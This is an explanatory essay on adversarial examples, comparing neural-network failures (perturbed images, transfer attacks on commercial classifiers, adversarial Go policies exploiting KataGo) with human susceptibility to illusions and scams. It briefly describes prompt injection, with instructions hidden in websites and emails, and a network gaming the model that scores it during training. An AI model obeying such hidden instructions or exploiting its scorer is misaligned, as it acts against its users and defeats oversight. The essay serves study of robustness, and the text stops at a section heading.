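# Do adversarial weaknesses show that neural networks have hit a limit? The comparison with human susceptibility to manipulation

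## What is an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is an input that an opponent has chosen to make a system err. In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with about 60 per cent confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then changed every number in the image by a tiny amount, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99 per cent confidence. The two pictures look the same to people. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the shift is too small to change the image at the precision used for publication.

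Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. The limit reading holds that they reveal a limit on what neural networks can achieve as engineers now build and train them, because a system that really knew what a panda was would still recognize one after invisible noise was added. The ordinary-fallibility reading holds that every finite learner has weaknesses an opponent can exploit. On this view, people fall for illusions, scams and slick persuasion, and they look sturdier than networks partly because nobody can search a human mind for weak points the way one can search a network. Both sides can quote the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. It compared image classifiers to a "Potemkin village" and allowed that one might think the whole model family "intrinsically flawed". But it also called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", because deep networks, unlike simpler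 linear models, can at least represent functions that resist attack.

### What a network computes, and what its accuracy measures

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, becomes a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this layer after layer until it has one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. A training program sets the weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

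Developers then test the network on examples kept out of training and report the share it gets right. That share is an average over inputs much like the training data. Robustness is performance on the worst inputs an opponent can find, and it can be very poor even when the average is excellent. One kind of network in the 2014 experiments misread about 1 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits but 89.4 per cent of digits that the researchers had altered to fool it.

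### The definition

Write x for the original input, f(x) for the network's answer, which we assume is correct, and δ for the change an attacker makes. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if three things hold:

1. The network's answer changes: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).
2. The change is small: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
3. The correct answer for x + δ is still the correct answer for x.

The bars in the second line stand for some measure of size, often the largest change to any single value. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

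In practice, researchers mostly choose a small ε and assume the third condition, that the right answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this assumption can fail on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into what human readers see as a 5, and a network that still answers "3" is then wrong. The researchers also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white) could change its answer from the correct one. When they altered digits by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human readers in only 12 per cent of cases, because its stability also kept its answer the same when the digit had changed.

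A better measure of size would help, but Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building one that always tracks the true labels is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. Any robustness score therefore depends partly on the measure of size used.

The third condition also matters for the comparison with people. In most image experiments, human judgement determines the correct answer, so people cannot be wrong and every disagreement counts as an error by the network. A fair test of human vision needs another standard, such as a ruler measurement of two lines that look unequal.

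### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda with arithmetic that already works for the simplest classifier. Suppose a model computes a single score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and answers "gibbon" if s is positive and "panda" if it is negative. Adding δ to the input moves the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. The attacker may shift each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise a value wherever its weight is positive and lower it wherever its weight is negative, because then every product in the sum is positive and nothing cancels. If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring signs, the score moves by ε × m × n.

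For a photograph, with n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255 (the smallest step an ordinary image file can record), the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, a standard method for converting such a score into a probability, that is enough to raise the probability of "gibbon" from 5 per cent to 95 per cent.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, the products are as often negative as positive, so on average the score does not move. In any one trial it moves a little. If every weight has size m, each product has variance ε²m². The products are independent, so their variances add up to nε²m², and the typical movement is the square root of that, ε × m × √n. This is about 0.015, and an increase of that size takes "gibbon" from 5 per cent to roughly 5.07.

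Dividing one result by the other gives

εmn ÷ εm√n = √n ≈ 388.

The aligned change has 388 times the effect of the random one, though it changes no pixel by a larger amount. The ratio is exactly √n, where n is the number of inputs, only when all weights are equal in size. If the weights follow a bell curve, it is about 310. In both cases, the ratio grows with n. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, it is 28 if the weights are equal in size.

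Experiments support this. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error had 99 per cent error after aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel, which leave the digits legible to people. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small effects therefore add up in them in the same way. Adversarial training, in which a system learns from attacks on itself, cut the 89.4 per cent error mentioned above to 17.9 per cent. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error between 86 and 91 per cent, about what one would expect if random noise hardly changes the score. They did not claim that linearity accounts for every error, and their tests did not explain some of the mistakes that different models share.

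### Discovery, and the older methods

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected that imperceptible changes to an image would not alter a good network's correct label, since such changes do not normally turn one object into another. They used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, it found one that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled all the altered images "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Digits so noisy that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while much smaller targeted changes reduced accuracy to zero.

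Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial inputs as lying in rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued instead that they fill broad regions, and that the direction of a change to an input matters more than the exact point it reaches.

The 2013 tests also included plain linear classifiers with no hidden layers. The least constrained of these failed under changes about as large, on average, as those that fooled networks with two hidden layers. Security researchers already knew that linear classifiers could be fooled. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in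 2013) describes attacks on software that sorts harmful PDF files from harmless ones. A linear support vector machine, a popular method at the time, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions to a file. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool, largely because the search procedure stalled on flat stretches of their scoring function. A modified search did better, so a failed attack may reflect a weakness in the attack more than the robustness of the system.

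*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared five methods on handwritten digits: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar stored examples. All five were vulnerable to adversarial inputs. On inputs made against the other methods, the decision tree did worst, with error rates between 47 and 89 per cent, and the deep network did best, with rates between 1 and 38 per cent. Any conclusion drawn from this weakness therefore applies to a wide family of learning methods, and deep networks are not obviously the most vulnerable of them.

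### What the attacker can see

How easily an attacker finds a weakness depends on their access to the system. With white-box access, the attacker sees the system's internals, including its weights, and can calculate whether to raise or lower each input value. With grey-box access, the attacker can query part of the system freely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had grey-box access in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where they could run the Go program's neural network on any position without reading its weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only final outputs. Some researchers define grey-box access differently. For Biggio and Roli, a grey-box attacker typically knows what kind of learning method is in use but has neither its training data nor its weights.

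Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a system less than one might think, because an attack made against one system often works on another that does the same job. This is called transfer. Papernot and colleagues trained a stand-in model on the answers to 800 queries and used it to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier got 96 per cent of the resulting inputs wrong, and Google's got 89 per cent wrong.

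A con artist can watch what a victim says and does but cannot read the victim's synapses, or wipe the victim's memory and try ten thousand variations of the same lie, as an attacker with full access to a neural network effectively can. The view that adversarial weaknesses are ordinary fallibility relies heavily on this difference. Goodfellow thought that transfer, where an input made to fool one model also fools another, allowed a comparison despite it. He argued that if brains made the same kind of mistakes as networks, images made to fool networks would be optical illusions for us, and that they are not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites later evidence that some of these images do fool people who have only limited time to look.

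### Images, games, text and people

Altered images are the oldest case and the easiest to define. In games, an attacker can usually change what the opponent perceives only by acting, so the rules of the game limit the attack, rather than a bound ε. An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it is good play in general. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such policies for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, where a runner has to get past a blocker, a normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker never stood up; it lay on the ground in odd postures and won 86 per cent. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in the way. Strange behaviour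 alone does not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent.

Language models, which produce text in response to text, can be attacked through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Attackers can hide these instructions in websites, emails and documents, according to *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to applications built on these models, which blur the line between data and instructions. A hidden instruction may be long and perfectly legible, so a limit on its size means little. The user's request replaces the correct label as the thing that stays fixed.

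The human counterpart of an adversarial input is manipulation, which means steering a person's beliefs or choices by exploiting weaknesses in how they judge, without giving good reasons. The human weaknesses compared with those of networks range from visual illusions to biases in judgement and susceptibility to scams and persuasion. Illusions are the closest match. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Wiyatno and colleagues suggest that illusions and adversarial examples share a cause, which is that both present inputs unlike natural ones to a system that normally works well.

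To cover scams and persuasion, the definition needs a version of the third condition. Someone who changes her mind because of good evidence hasn't made a mistake, since the evidence changed what she should believe. Influence counts as manipulation only if it works without such reasons. In practice, manipulation is harder to identify than an adversarial image, because researchers often have no agreed right answer about what a person should believe or buy.

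## Why might such weaknesses mark a limit, and what would show that they do?

Both readings predict that neural networks will have exploitable weaknesses, so one more example does little to decide between them. Evidence for a limit would need to be a weakness with some feature that would be surprising if networks were merely fallible in the ordinary way. One candidate comes from the board game Go, where Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy that beat KataGo, a program that outplays the best professionals. Human experts then learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help, and they also consistently beat superhuman programs.

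### The argument from a teachable trick

The argument that some people drew from this result concerns deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. It has five premises:

1. A person can learn a strategy that reliably beats a superhuman Go program, even though the strategy is bad Go.
2. The program keeps losing to that strategy until engineers retrain it, and an attacker can then find a new one.
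3. No strategy that is bad in general and easy for another player to learn would reliably beat a human professional.
4. If such a strategy did exist, a professional would stop falling for it after a loss or two.
5. The best explanation of these differences is that deep learning lacks something important to general intelligence, which larger networks trained in the same way will not acquire.

If the premises hold, the Go result is evidence, though not proof, of a ceiling on deep learning. Someone who accepts this argument can grant that some bizarre sequence of moves might defeat a professional, perhaps by setting off a seizure, but finds it hard to believe that another player could learn such a sequence with modest effort. The existence of an exploit therefore matters much less than how easily a person can learn it and how poorly the program recovers from it.

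Evidence supports premises 1 and 2. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' summary of their project, the strategy beat KataGo more than 97 per cent of the time at superhuman settings and was simple enough for an amateur to copy. Two kinds of adversarial training protected the program against that strategy, but new adversaries then beat the retrained versions. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about professionals that nobody has properly tested. Premise 5 is an inference from the other four.

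In *David beats Go-liath*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus took a human victory over a leading Go program as one more sign that what deep learning systems do "just isn't the same as what people do". Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the Go research, had just won 14 of 15 games against the program. Marcus had long wondered how AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would handle odd styles of play missing from its training data. He compared the defeat with driverless cars' trouble in rare situations and chatbots' wild errors, and concluded that we can never be sure such systems will apply what they have learned to new circumstances. He also quoted Stuart Russell, another co-author of the research, who thought people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

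Marcus's version doesn't need premises 3 and 4, because it makes no claim about how well a professional would do against an adversary trained to beat her. That makes it easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A network can work differently from a person without being more limited in what it can achieve. And a system we can't be sure of in new circumstances may still handle most of them.

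An older version of the argument attributes the weaknesses to the design of the networks. In *Adversarial red flag* (2016), Piekniewski argued that image networks respond to disconnected textures and other low-level features, not to how the parts of a scene fit together. The same altered images often fooled networks of different designs, so he thought the whole family of networks was at fault. He suspected the cause was their feedforward structure, in which signals run from input to output without looping back. He wrote that adversarial training might help a bit but could never remove every weakness, because harmful images almost certainly far outnumber ordinary ones. He thought the field might be in a dead end.

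His forecast about holes fits the retrained Go programs, which fell to new attacks. His forecast of a dead end did not come true. Five years later, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) listed deep networks that classified natural images as well as people or better, defeated masters of Go and StarCraft II, and predicted how proteins fold better than specialists did. Evidently a method can keep its holes and still improve at many other tasks. Anyone who infers a general limit from the holes has to explain why that improvement should stop.

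### Replies

The most common reply is that premise 3, the claim that no easily learned trick would beat a professional, overlooks a difference in access. The Go adversary practised on a frozen copy of KataGo. Suppose a program could practise on one professional in the same way, by travelling back in time after each game, millions of times. A good amateur who studied the records might find that she has a mistaken belief about some type of position, which she has never noticed and which he can exploit every time. He might also find nothing. We don't know which he would find, so we can't assume premise 3 is true. Chess players already do something similar on a small scale when they use computers to prepare moves that are not objectively best but that a human opponent will probably answer badly.

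The researchers did try their adversary on a person. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. This gives only weak support for premise 3, because the test had a flaw, which the team acknowledges in *Human games*, its page on the match. The adversary chose its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, but it had no accurate model of Wang, so it treated him as a version of KataGo with almost no time to search ahead. The match shows that an attack built for KataGo fails against a person, but not whether an attack built for a person would fail. *Human games* also reports that the adversary transferred poorly even to other versions of KataGo, which makes its failure against a human even less informative.

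Other critics answer premise 3 with examples. Con artists, cult recruiters and stage magicians lead people into predictable mistakes, and they teach one another how to do it. Some victims are exploited for years, as in abusive relationships, which counts against premise 4, the claim that people quickly stop falling for a trick. Visual illusions also count partly against it. The lines of the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to someone who has measured them, although she no longer believes they are.

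A defender of the argument can limit the comparison to Go. No one is known to beat human players by tricking them with strange moves, though ambitious players would have every reason to learn how. Their failure to find such a trick is some evidence that none exists. But it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because no player has had anything like the access to a human opponent that the adversarial program had to the Go program it attacked.

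Another reply is to grant the facts but dispute premise 5, the step from repeated losses to a missing ingredient of intelligence. A simple chess program, which searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a mediocre formula, beats most people every time, and most of them never learn to beat it. Nobody infers from this that people lack general intelligence. The parallel is imperfect, because the chess program wins by playing better chess, whereas the Go adversary is so weak that a novice can beat it. We expect people to keep losing to a stronger player, but a strong player's repeated losses to a weak one need an explanation. Still, the chess example shows that failure to adapt within one game need not reflect a general defect.

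Premise 5 also has a simpler alternative, which is that the program doesn't remember its defeats. A professional who loses to a trick remembers it, and other professionals hear about it. A Go program's weights stay fixed once training ends, so a defeat doesn't change how it plays the next game. Perhaps the program lacks only a way to keep learning. Defenders of the argument answer that even when engineers retrain the program, it needs a great many games against the trick, while a person needs one or two, so the important difference is how much each learns from a single example. Some researchers expect that difference to shrink as networks grow, since larger networks seem to learn more from the same data. The Go result alone does not settle this empirical disagreement.

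### Four meanings of "limit"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "limit", which people use for at least four different claims.

In its strongest sense, a limit means that an architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections, could not produce the right behaviour at any size or with any setting of the weights. An exploit is almost no evidence of such a limit, because it tests only one setting of the weights. Retraining made KataGo resist the original Go strategy, which is evidence against such a limit in that case. However, the original attack still worked against a program the Go researchers trained using a vision transformer, an architecture quite different from KataGo's.

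Perhaps weights that would avoid the weakness exist, but training fails to find them. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes such a case. When researchers showed image networks a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, most of the networks classified it as an elephant, and some researchers saw this as a crucial difference between artificial and biological vision. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on images in which texture gave no clue to the category. Those networks learned to use shape and classified the picture as a cat. The architecture had been capable of this already, but ordinary training images did not require it.

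Other people mean by a limit that a weakness will survive more scale: more weights, data and computing power, with the method unchanged. Only a trend can show this, and one program, however strong, gives only one data point. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, makes a narrower claim, which the Go result supports. The system surpassed top professionals in the common case but did worse than an amateur in certain situations, although some people had assumed that such weaknesses would disappear once systems became capable enough. Superhuman play therefore doesn't guarantee safety from such attacks, but the result leaves open whether exploits become harder to find as systems improve.

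Finally, there may be a limit to what people can trust a system to do when somebody is trying to break it. The researchers worry about critical infrastructure and automated trading, where attackers have much to gain, and about AI systems that oversee other AI systems. A network whose behaviour is scored by another network during training can improve its score by finding cases that the scorer misjudges. A limit on trust can exist without any of the others, because even if exploits were rare and becoming rarer, an operator might have no way of knowing whether an attacker had found one.

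These claims need different evidence, and the arguments above support different ones. Piekniewski's suspicion of feedforward networks concerns architecture, while Premise 5 concerns training and scale. Marcus's doubt about new circumstances is mainly about trust, and trusting people raises much the same problem. For example, a bank may require two signatures on a large payment partly because a swindler could deceive any one employee.

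### What makes a comparison fair

Most of the argument depends on comparing networks with people, and psychologists have long compared unlike minds. Firestone borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, but she knows the past tense of "swim". If she fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin, she lacks the knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

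A better test can make an apparent difference in competence disappear, or it can confirm it. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore measured where babies looked, and found that they stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers never learn to speak English, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

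A loss to an adversarial policy shows only that a network performed badly. To show that the network lacks competence, researchers would have to remove the obstacles that might explain the loss and see whether the network still loses. In comparisons between networks and people, the obstacles to look for are differences in access, time, memory and sensory resolution.

Access includes both the number of attempts an attacker gets and the ability to fit the attack to the victim. In an experiment on image recognition, Ullman and colleagues showed people ever smaller patches of photographs and found that their accuracy collapsed below a critical patch size. The accuracy of networks fell gradually on the same patches, and the researchers concluded that people and networks recognize objects in fundamentally different ways. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues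 chose patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy also collapsed at a critical size. A strategy fitted to KataGo is likewise a poor test of human players. A fair test would fit a strategy to them, with as many attempts and as much freedom to start again as the attackers of KataGo had.

Time matters because people can look at an image twice, whereas a feedforward network processes it in one pass. Firestone suggests that such networks correspond better to the first fast stages of human vision than to slower, more flexible thought. Researchers can make the conditions more alike by showing people the image only briefly. In Go, they can vary how long the program searches before it moves. Memory matters too, because people remember earlier games and the program cannot. A fair test would let the program learn between games or use human players who have not met the trick before.

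Sensory resolution is the clearest case. A network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person sees the image on a screen, through an eye that is sharp only at the centre of its view. Firestone points out that when a change is too small for the screen to show, we can't learn anything about how people's minds process images from their immunity to it. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. To make the networks classify a cat as a dog, the search had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly tended to call it a dog. Buckner describes this way of challenging the difference between human and machine vision as still controversial. Even so, the experiment shows that a limitation in what a system takes in can produce what looks like a deep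 difference in how it thinks.

How researchers test people also affects the result. An earlier team had distorted spoken commands so that a speech-recognition program still recognized them while people seemed to hear only noise. None of the team's listeners could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made recordings by the same method but set easier tasks, in five experiments with 100 recruits each. Listeners could tell the recordings from reversed copies, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and solve simple sums. They had understood more than they could write down. Because the speech-recognition program was not a neural network, the finding mainly shows that a demanding test of people can exaggerate the gap between them and a machine.

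Neural networks sometimes fail even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All of them performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network did no better than chance after a million. Firestone looked for some unfairness in the comparison that would explain the gap and found none. People's eyesight did not explain it, both sides chose between the same two answers, and ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. He concluded that these networks, like Nim, probably lacked the competence. His conclusion covers only feedforward networks of that period. But the case is a good model for arguing that a weakness marks a limit, because the difference remained after the researchers had addressed the obvious alternative explanations.

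Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. For example, researchers once compared children who sat on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees whom strangers tested from behind Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in results to species. Premise 4 carries a similar risk because it describes a professional at her best, alert and willing to admit that her understanding was wrong. Nobody has measured how often professionals fall for the same trick again.

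Buckner also questions the usual comparison of training data, which matters for the claim that people learn more from each example. AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, at least 2,000 times as many as Lee Sedol, who cannot have played more than 50,000. Buckner thinks we undercount human experience. People take in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain then replays the experience during sleep and daydreams. Common sense would count the ten minutes as one training example, but by his estimate they might count as tens of thousands. For replay to close the gap in Go, Lee's brain would have had to replay each of his games about 2,000 times. Buckner writes of many thousands of replays, but he admits that it is hard to say how to count them. The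 raw totals therefore overstate the human advantage by an unknown amount, and a large advantage may well remain.

Buckner's other caution applies to both sides. People can define a competence in different ways, so a disagreement about values can look like one about facts. He is suspicious of critics who say that a machine lacks "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence, because they can tighten the definition each time a machine meets it. The remedy is to specify the competence before running the test. For example, a test can show whether a Go program correctly judges if a group of stones will survive, but it may not show whether the program "really knows Go" until someone says what would count. Buckner does not claim to have shown that networks and people are alike. He leaves open whether networks can apply what they learn to radically different tasks, and a limit might lie there.

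### How much should an exploit change one's mind?

A small calculation shows why the kind of exploit matters more than the fact that one exists. Let L be the hypothesis that deep learning faces a limit, in the sense that present training methods will keep leaving serious weaknesses however large the network becomes. Suppose someone begins by giving L a probability of 20 per cent. This figure and the ones that follow are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence E, is

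P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) ÷ [P(E | L) × P(L) + P(E | not L) × P(not L)].

Here P(E | L) is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a limit. Suppose the evidence is that researchers have found some exploit in a strong network. If there is a limit, they were certain to find one, so the probability is 1.0. If there is no limit, they were still very likely to, so call it 0.95. Then

P(L | E) = 1.0 × 0.20 ÷ (1.0 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.20 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.21.

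The discovery has raised the probability of a limit from 20 to 21 per cent. Now suppose that engineers repair the network several times and attackers get through each time. Give this a probability of 0.8 if there is a limit and 0.4 if there is not. Starting from the unrounded result of the first step, 0.208,

P(L | E) = 0.8 × 0.208 ÷ (0.8 × 0.208 + 0.4 × 0.792) ≈ 0.34.

An exploit that survives repeated defences is twice as likely if there is a limit, so finding one raises the belief in a limit to 34 per cent. If the defences had held, the probability of that result would have been 0.2 with a limit and 0.6 without one, and the belief would have dropped to about 8 per cent. The experiment is worth running because either result would change the belief considerably. A search for another exploit in an undefended network would contribute much less to this debate, though it may help the people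 who maintain the system.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.4, which is the chance that an ordinary fallible learner would also keep failing after repairs. Someone who puts that chance at 0.7, perhaps because security engineers are used to seeing patched software broken again, ends up at 23 per cent, while someone who puts it at 0.2 ends up at 51 per cent. The two can agree on every fact about the Go programs and still disagree about whether they show a limit, because they have different expectations of learners in general. If people also keep failing in new ways after each lesson, 0.4 is too low.

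Repeating the second step for every failed defence would be a mistake, because defences often resemble one another. Two of the Go defences were forms of adversarial training, so once one had failed, the other's failure was less surprising and should have changed the probability less. Counting three such failures as independent, each twice as likely if there is a limit as if there is not, would wrongly raise the probability from 21 to 68 per cent.

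### Tests that would separate the two readings

Useful tests are those on which the two readings make different predictions. Five are worth running, and each needs some care.

Researchers need to measure the effort an attack takes in the same units for small and large systems, such as the number of games or queries the attacker needs. Counting successful attacks isn't enough, because a determined attacker may succeed against both systems but work a thousand times harder against one of them. Recovery is a fair test only if the system can learn between encounters. Almost any repair will stop the attack that prompted it, so testing whether a repair generalizes requires a new attacker who knows about it.

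Equal access is the hardest condition to meet. The nearest substitute is to develop an attack by testing it on many people, or on a model of how people respond, and then try it on others who have never seen it.

Attacks that transfer between similar systems are weak evidence of a limit. The original Go attack worked on other superhuman programs without retraining, which suggests that they share a flaw. But learners with similar designs and experience will share mistakes whether or not they have hit a limit. The Müller-Lyer illusion fools a great many people, for example, and that doesn't prove that the brain is a dead end. Attacks that transfer between systems with little in common are more informative, especially those that transfer between networks and people.

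The predictions below concern limits on what networks learn in training and on what scale can fix, because these five tests do not bear directly on what an architecture can represent. That is partly a question for mathematics. Good results on all five would not remove the problem of trust either, since an operator could still face an attacker who has found a new method.

| Test | Prediction if there is a limit | Prediction if networks are fallible in the ordinary way |
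|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack as systems grow | Stays roughly level, even as ordinary performance improves | Rises with size and better training, though it never becomes infinite |
| Recovery after being fooled, with learning switched on | The system needs a great many losses before it stops falling for the same trick | The number of losses falls towards the human figure |
| Generalization of a fix | A fresh attacker soon finds a close variant, repair after repair | Each repair also blocks related attacks, and new ones take more work to find |
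| Vulnerability under equal access | People resist attacks fitted to them much better than networks do | People also fall for attacks fitted to them, though the attacks look different |
| Transfer | Attacks cross between networks with very different designs and training, but not to people | Attacks cross mainly between systems with similar training, and some reach people once time and eyesight are matched |

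## What do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show?

The Go experiments provide evidence on two questions that divide competing interpretations of adversarial weaknesses: whether a repair also stops related attacks, and whether attacks take more resources as a system improves. A win rate against a Go program means little unless we know how much the program searched before each move.

### How KataGo chooses a move

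Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to follow likely moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It then runs the network on that position and uses the result to revise its scores for the moves that led there. Go programmers call each of these passes a visit. With a single visit, KataGo plays the move its network gives the highest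 probability. With 4,096 visits, it examines roughly four thousand positions before every move.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training then adjusts its network to better predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022 played at the level of a top-100 European player without search, and was stronger than the best humans with 128 visits of search per move.

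Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. One might expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because when one side finds a trick that wins games, training teaches the other side to avoid it. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go also limits an attacker, which can only place a legal stone or pass.

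### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

The researchers trained their adversary by much the same method, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it up to a later version or one with more search.

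The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules common in computer Go, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones that human players would agree to remove. The adversary left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too and won on points. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of these games to the adversary, which was trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a hand-written rule about when to pass.

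The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched version. The training took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor, here a V100, running for a day), or between 10 and 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, depending on the estimate. The second adversary's strategy did not rely on passing.

### A group in a ring

Most groups in Go are branching chains, but occasionally one joins up with itself to form a ring around enemy stones. Researchers call this a cyclic group, and the adversary wins by getting KataGo to build one.

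The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly builds a wall around the ring, which now has enemy stones inside and out and is running short of liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the few stones trapped inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

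In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

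More search helps KataGo but does not remove the weakness. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search for a billion visits. It chose a losing move every time. One reason is that the adversary had learned to set its traps further in advance. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo made the fatal mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when an earlier version of the adversary played against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

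Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings to beat several more top programs.

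The adversary plays badly. Wang and colleagues put it on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Novices can therefore beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Some of the novices' success may be luck. During training, the adversary got worse at beating one of KataGo's early networks and better at beating later, stronger ones. The team's expert thought that the early network was no better at detecting the danger than the others, but that it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

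### Three attempts at a repair

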